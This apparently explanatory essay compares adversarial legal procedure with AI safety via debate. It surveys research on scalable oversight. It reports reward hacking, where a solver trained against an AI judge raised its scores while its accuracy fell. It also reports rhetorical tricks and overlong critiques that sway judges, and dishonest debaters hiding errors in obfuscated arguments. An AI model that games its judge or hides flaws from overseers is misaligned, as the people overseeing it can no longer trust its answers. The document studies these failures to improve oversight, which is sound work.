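A trusting judge who sees no report awards the average loss, $6,000. The landlord therefore shows a report of a $2,000 loss but hides one of a $10,000 loss, leaving the tenant $4,000 short. A sceptical judge reasons that a landlord with a $2,000 report would have shown it, so the loss must be $6,000 or $10,000, which average $8,000. But if hiding the report leads to an $8,000 award, a landlord with a $6,000 report will show it too. Only a landlord with a $10,000 report has no reason to show it, so the judge awards $10,000 when no report is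 shown, and the award always matches the loss.

Now suppose the judge is trusting but the tenant has a copy of the report. The tenant shows it if the loss is $10,000, the landlord shows it if the loss is $2,000, and neither needs to if the loss is $6,000. The judge is again right every time, without thinking about anyone's motives. The judge's initial guess does not matter, because a wrong guess always hurts one party, who will then correct it.

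Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, that a decision-maker who is well informed about the issues and the parties' motives may not need competing parties. Competition does not generally make up for a lack of this knowledge, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure, which is that some party must want the decision-maker to know the facts, whatever they are.

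That party also needs to have the evidence. Suppose the tenant has no copy of the report, and there is only a 50% chance that the landlord ever commissioned one. The landlord may now be silent because there is no report, so the sceptical judge's best award after silence is $7,000. A landlord who hides a report of a $10,000 loss saves $3,000, while landlords who have no report pay $1,000 more than the average loss. Discovery before trial reduces this problem by giving both sides the same documents.

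The example also assumes that the judge can verify the report. If the landlord could forge a $2,000 report without detection, every landlord would produce one and the judge would learn nothing from it. Citing an invented case is a forgery of this kind. Rules against false authority matter because opposing advocates cannot inform a judge who has no way to tell real evidence from fake.

### Why two partisans may search better than one neutral investigator

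In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that two partisans may have stronger reasons to search for evidence than one neutral investigator. Their argument applies when nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so pay has to depend on the decision.

Suppose a search for evidence on either side succeeds 40% of the time. The judge compromises unless the evidence favours only one side, and a neutral investigator earns a bonus only when the judge doesn't compromise. Searching one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching both sides raises that by only eight percentage points, to 48%, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. For an advocate who earns a bonus only by winning, searching raises the chance of a bonus from zero to 24%.

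If each search costs $1,200, a $5,000 bonus is enough to make an advocate search. A neutral investigator would need $15,000 to do the second search. The advantage of using advocates shrinks if the employer can pay for the evidence itself or check the investigator's work.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that hearing from opposing parties is better than having a neutral arbitrator investigate, even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a landlord is more likely than a tenant to have a survey of the building. If neither produces one, the judge can treat the landlord's silence as a sign that the survey was unfavourable, but an arbitrator who searches and finds nothing has no such sign to go on.

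Other economists are less confident in adversarial procedure. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that compares each side's most favourable evidence and an inquisitorial court that averages all the evidence. Neither court was always better, because the parties know more but the inquisitor is neutral. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi) finds that letting a party test its opponent in front of the judge makes decisions worse unless the court has suitable safeguards.

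### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied the adversarial idea to AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI picks the winner. Developers then use the result to train the debaters. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes. If so, training would reward honest answers even to questions the judge could not answer alone.

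Debate can also save the judge work by narrowing the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the program.

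In a debate where each round divides the disputed material into ten parts and pursues one, six rounds reduce a million steps to one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power can use this kind of debate to settle problems far too complex to check directly. The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

### What experiments on debate found

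Two studies from 2024 reached different results on whether debate between AI systems helps a judge answer questions correctly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about passages that the judge could not read. Debate helped judges weaker than the debaters, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters could, and there debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

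Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the hidden passages may explain the difference. Quoting a hidden passage gives the judge new evidence, which is easier than helping the judge evaluate evidence they already have, and courts need both kinds of help.

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder kind with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended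 to summarise the critic's claims without testing them. Five pairings are too few to show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested debate on people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then either read a debate or questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and chose again. Several AI judges took a similar test.

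| Judge | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Only the improvements for people who read debates and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. The human result is encouraging, but the debate group's 57.6% accuracy could be luck, because guessing would be right 50% of the time and the percentages imply only about 92 participants in that group. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, which gave it more room to improve.

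Rhetorical tricks may help an AI debater win even when it is wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

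Such tricks would probably work less well in a real debate than they did in the experiment. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or the empty jargon, as a good lawyer would.

### Training debaters to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. Training is a harder test because it gives them many chances to find what fools the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models that learn to satisfy an AI judge that has no answer key. The same problem appeared without training when a system generated several answers and submitted the one the judge rated highest. A lawyer who generates many briefs with AI and picks the one an AI judge rates highest would be making the same kind of selection.

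In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a Google model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the solver faced the judge alone, its scores rose while its accuracy fell, which is called reward hacking. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

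This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without the limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge preferred long critiques. The limit fixed that problem but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Debate training can therefore work, but developers have to find and block the tricks that work on a particular judge.

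### Errors that neither side can locate

An honest debater can be sure that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem. A judge who checks individual steps may not be able to tell a dishonest argument from an honest one, because almost all of the dishonest argument's steps are correct too. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

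For example, multiplying two very large primes gives a number that a computer can quickly show is not prime, though no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which. The debater then splits the range the opponent chose into ten smaller ones, and the opponent has to guess again.

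Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by changing what the opponent has to do. In prover-estimator debate, one system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true, so it can express doubt without locating the error. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the estimator's error. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge.

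In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover calls one of these figures too low, it gains 0.1 when the range has no factor and loses 0.9 when it has one. Nine of the ten ranges have no factor, so a prover that cannot tell which one does gains nothing on average and no longer benefits from hiding an error from both sides.

The estimator can also use low probabilities to attack a true argument. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only if its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to doubts about its parts.

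Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in legal arguments that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. This expectation is reasonable when several independent witnesses support the same fact. It is less convincing when a claim needs every one of its elements to succeed. Mata's claim, for example, failed because he sued too late. An argument with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10. The theory guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, the reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4. If ρ is 10, it is 1/10,000, which may be too small for a system to learn from.

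The prover loses, even if its claim is true, when nobody can find a stable argument for it. Like a burden of proof, this rule puts the risk of an unresolved question on the party making the claim. The rule is sensible for safety, but it would reject some correct and useful work.

The guarantees are mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem in July 2026. The method has also proved hard to put into practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to act as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's strategy hardly changed. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, but acknowledge that their models may have been too small. Because the models did not learn the basic task, the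 experiment could not test whether the method prevents obfuscation.

### Claims that someone can check

Experience with AI in courts bears on five conditions that AI debate also needs. The most basic is that someone can check the advocates' claims. Courts do this best when there is a record to consult. Even software detects citations to non-existent cases much more reliably than misstated holdings. The court evidence therefore supports using debate for questions that a lookup or a calculation can settle, such as which version of a library is installed.

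Researchers mostly test debate on questions with known answers because they need those answers to score the results. Developers also want to use debate for tasks without a known answer, such as judging a research plan. Elasky and colleagues say their results may not carry over to such tasks.

Some legal questions cannot be answered by looking them up, such as whether a bankruptcy pauses an airline treaty's deadline. Courts resolve these questions partly through authority. Once the highest court has ruled, its answer is the law for the courts below it, even if another reading was better. A ruling cannot make a flawed experiment work, so debate about facts has to meet a stricter standard of correctness than debate about law.

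### An able opponent on each side

The opponent exposed the invented cases in *Mata*, but in *Withers* both sides filed invented cases. An opponent's motive to find errors helps little unless the opponent also has the skill and makes the effort to find them.

Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial procedure can achieve a given level of justice at a lower cost to society. But skill and effort cost money, so each party's wealth limits its investigation, which can lead to large inequalities. A neutral investigation may then be better because the state controls the spending.

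AI debate has an advantage here because a developer can run the same model on both sides, so neither can outspend the other. A second copy also costs far less than a second law firm. But one side can still have an advantage even when both are equally able. In the maths experiment, the critic and the solver were the same model, yet the critic won almost every time until the researchers limited the length of its output. The prime-number example also shows that an equally able opponent may be unable to find a deliberately hidden flaw.

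### A penalty that reaches the responsible party

An AI system has no licence to lose and no money to pay a fine, so courts penalise the person who signs the filing. This can encourage the signer to check the system's work if the expected penalty outweighs the effort of checking. The approach works for citations because a careful lawyer can look them up. It works less well when the signer cannot judge the output, because the only safe choice may then be not to use it. Penalising the signer also does not improve the system unless customers' complaints or lawsuits lead its developer to change it.

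When an AI debater loses in training, the developer adjusts the model to make the losing behaviour less likely, which fining a lawyer cannot do. But ordinary debate training rewards a lie that helps the debater win, whereas courts penalise dishonesty itself. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco sanctioned the lawyers for invented citations even though real cases supported their legal points.

Developers could copy the courts by auditing some winning arguments and penalising any false evidence in them. If they audited 5% of the winners and caught every lie in that sample, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times what a lie gained to deter lying. Even then, training would teach the system to avoid only the lies that auditors can recognise. If someone discovers a fraud later, a court can reopen the matter, but a developer may have to retrain a system already in use.

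### A judge with time to decide

Busy judges save time by relying on advocates to narrow each dispute. Judges lose that time when advocates submit false citations, as happened in *Noland*. Debate depends on saving the judge time in the same way, since the judge examines only the small claim on which the two sides finally disagree.

Training requires far more decisions than people have time to make, so developers usually use AI judges. In the maths experiment, the judge voted eight times on each exchange. But AI judges may gain little from debate. The evidence that it helps them is mixed, and Suttle and Lillis found that even large commercial models favour the stronger advocate.

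Developers who train AI on people's judgments can discard the less confident ones, but a court has to decide every case that the parties do not settle or withdraw. Carro and colleagues asked people how confident they were after reading a debate. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. A developer could train on those alone, but one in four would still be wrong.

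Shorter debates may help too. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. But their judges could see the whole problem. A judge who depends on the parties for the facts may need a rebuttal to learn that a critique was misleading.

### Independent errors on the two sides

An opponent is unlikely to catch mistakes that it would make itself. Suppose an advocate makes a serious mistake in 10% of arguments. If the opponent misses 20% of those mistakes, 2% of arguments contain a serious mistake that nobody challenges. If the opponent has the same gaps in its knowledge as the advocate and misses 80%, the figure rises to 8%.

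Two debaters built on one model could easily have the same gaps. In the maths experiment, a single model played both roles. The critic's incentive to find faults may have partly offset any shared gaps, because the critic had to look for errors even in solutions it would have written itself. No study seems to have measured how often two AI advocates share a mistake.

Studies suggest that AI judges often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best individual judge, because the strongest judges' errors mostly overlapped. Using models from different companies may help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed several companies' models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model fell slightly,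 from 50.9% to 48.1%. But Demir found that two models from different companies often chose the same wrong legal holding, so mixing companies does not guarantee independent errors.

Opposing lawyers used to bring different training, experience and research habits to a case, but they may lose some of that independence if they use the same AI research tools. If a tool fails to find an important decision, neither brief will cite it, and the judge may not know to look for it. A debate between two copies of one model has the same weakness, because both copies may miss the same things.

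### Whether adversarial procedure is a model for AI oversight

Supporters of debate can point out that judges have long decided cases with help from advocates who know more than the judges do and want to win. Economic theory explains why this can work, and opposing lawyers have quickly exposed false authority in cases such as *Mata* and *Johnson*. Debate could improve on courts by giving both sides equal resources and narrowing a dispute more strictly than lawyers do.

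Sceptics can reply that courts rely on more than the contest between advocates. Discovery gives each side access to the other's evidence. Lawyers must disclose controlling authority against their own client if the opponent has missed it, and they can lose their licences for lying. Published decisions let anyone check a citation, and appeals can correct a judge's mistakes. Debate between AI systems has none of these protections unless developers build them. But even in courts that had all these protections, false citations got through in recent filings.

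The history of courts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because courts seldom learn whether a verdict was correct. They have used adversarial procedure for centuries, but nobody knows how often it finds the truth. Debate experiments are short and artificial, but researchers can at least compare the verdicts with known answers. The records of false authority show how well courts catch a particular kind of lie, but they provide little evidence of how often an honest but mistaken argument wins.

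The sceptics are right that pitting two capable advocates against each other is not enough. But developers can copy some of the courts' other safeguards fairly easily. They could require each debater to cite its sources and disclose evidence against its own side, keep a record of every debate, and have a second judge review a sample of the verdicts. It would be harder to make the two sides' errors independent, or to expose a flaw that neither side can find.

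Researchers could test each of these safeguards by running the same debates with and without it. The debates should be about questions with known answers, and some should include deliberately obfuscated arguments, since those are the hardest problem and a safeguard might catch only obvious lies.
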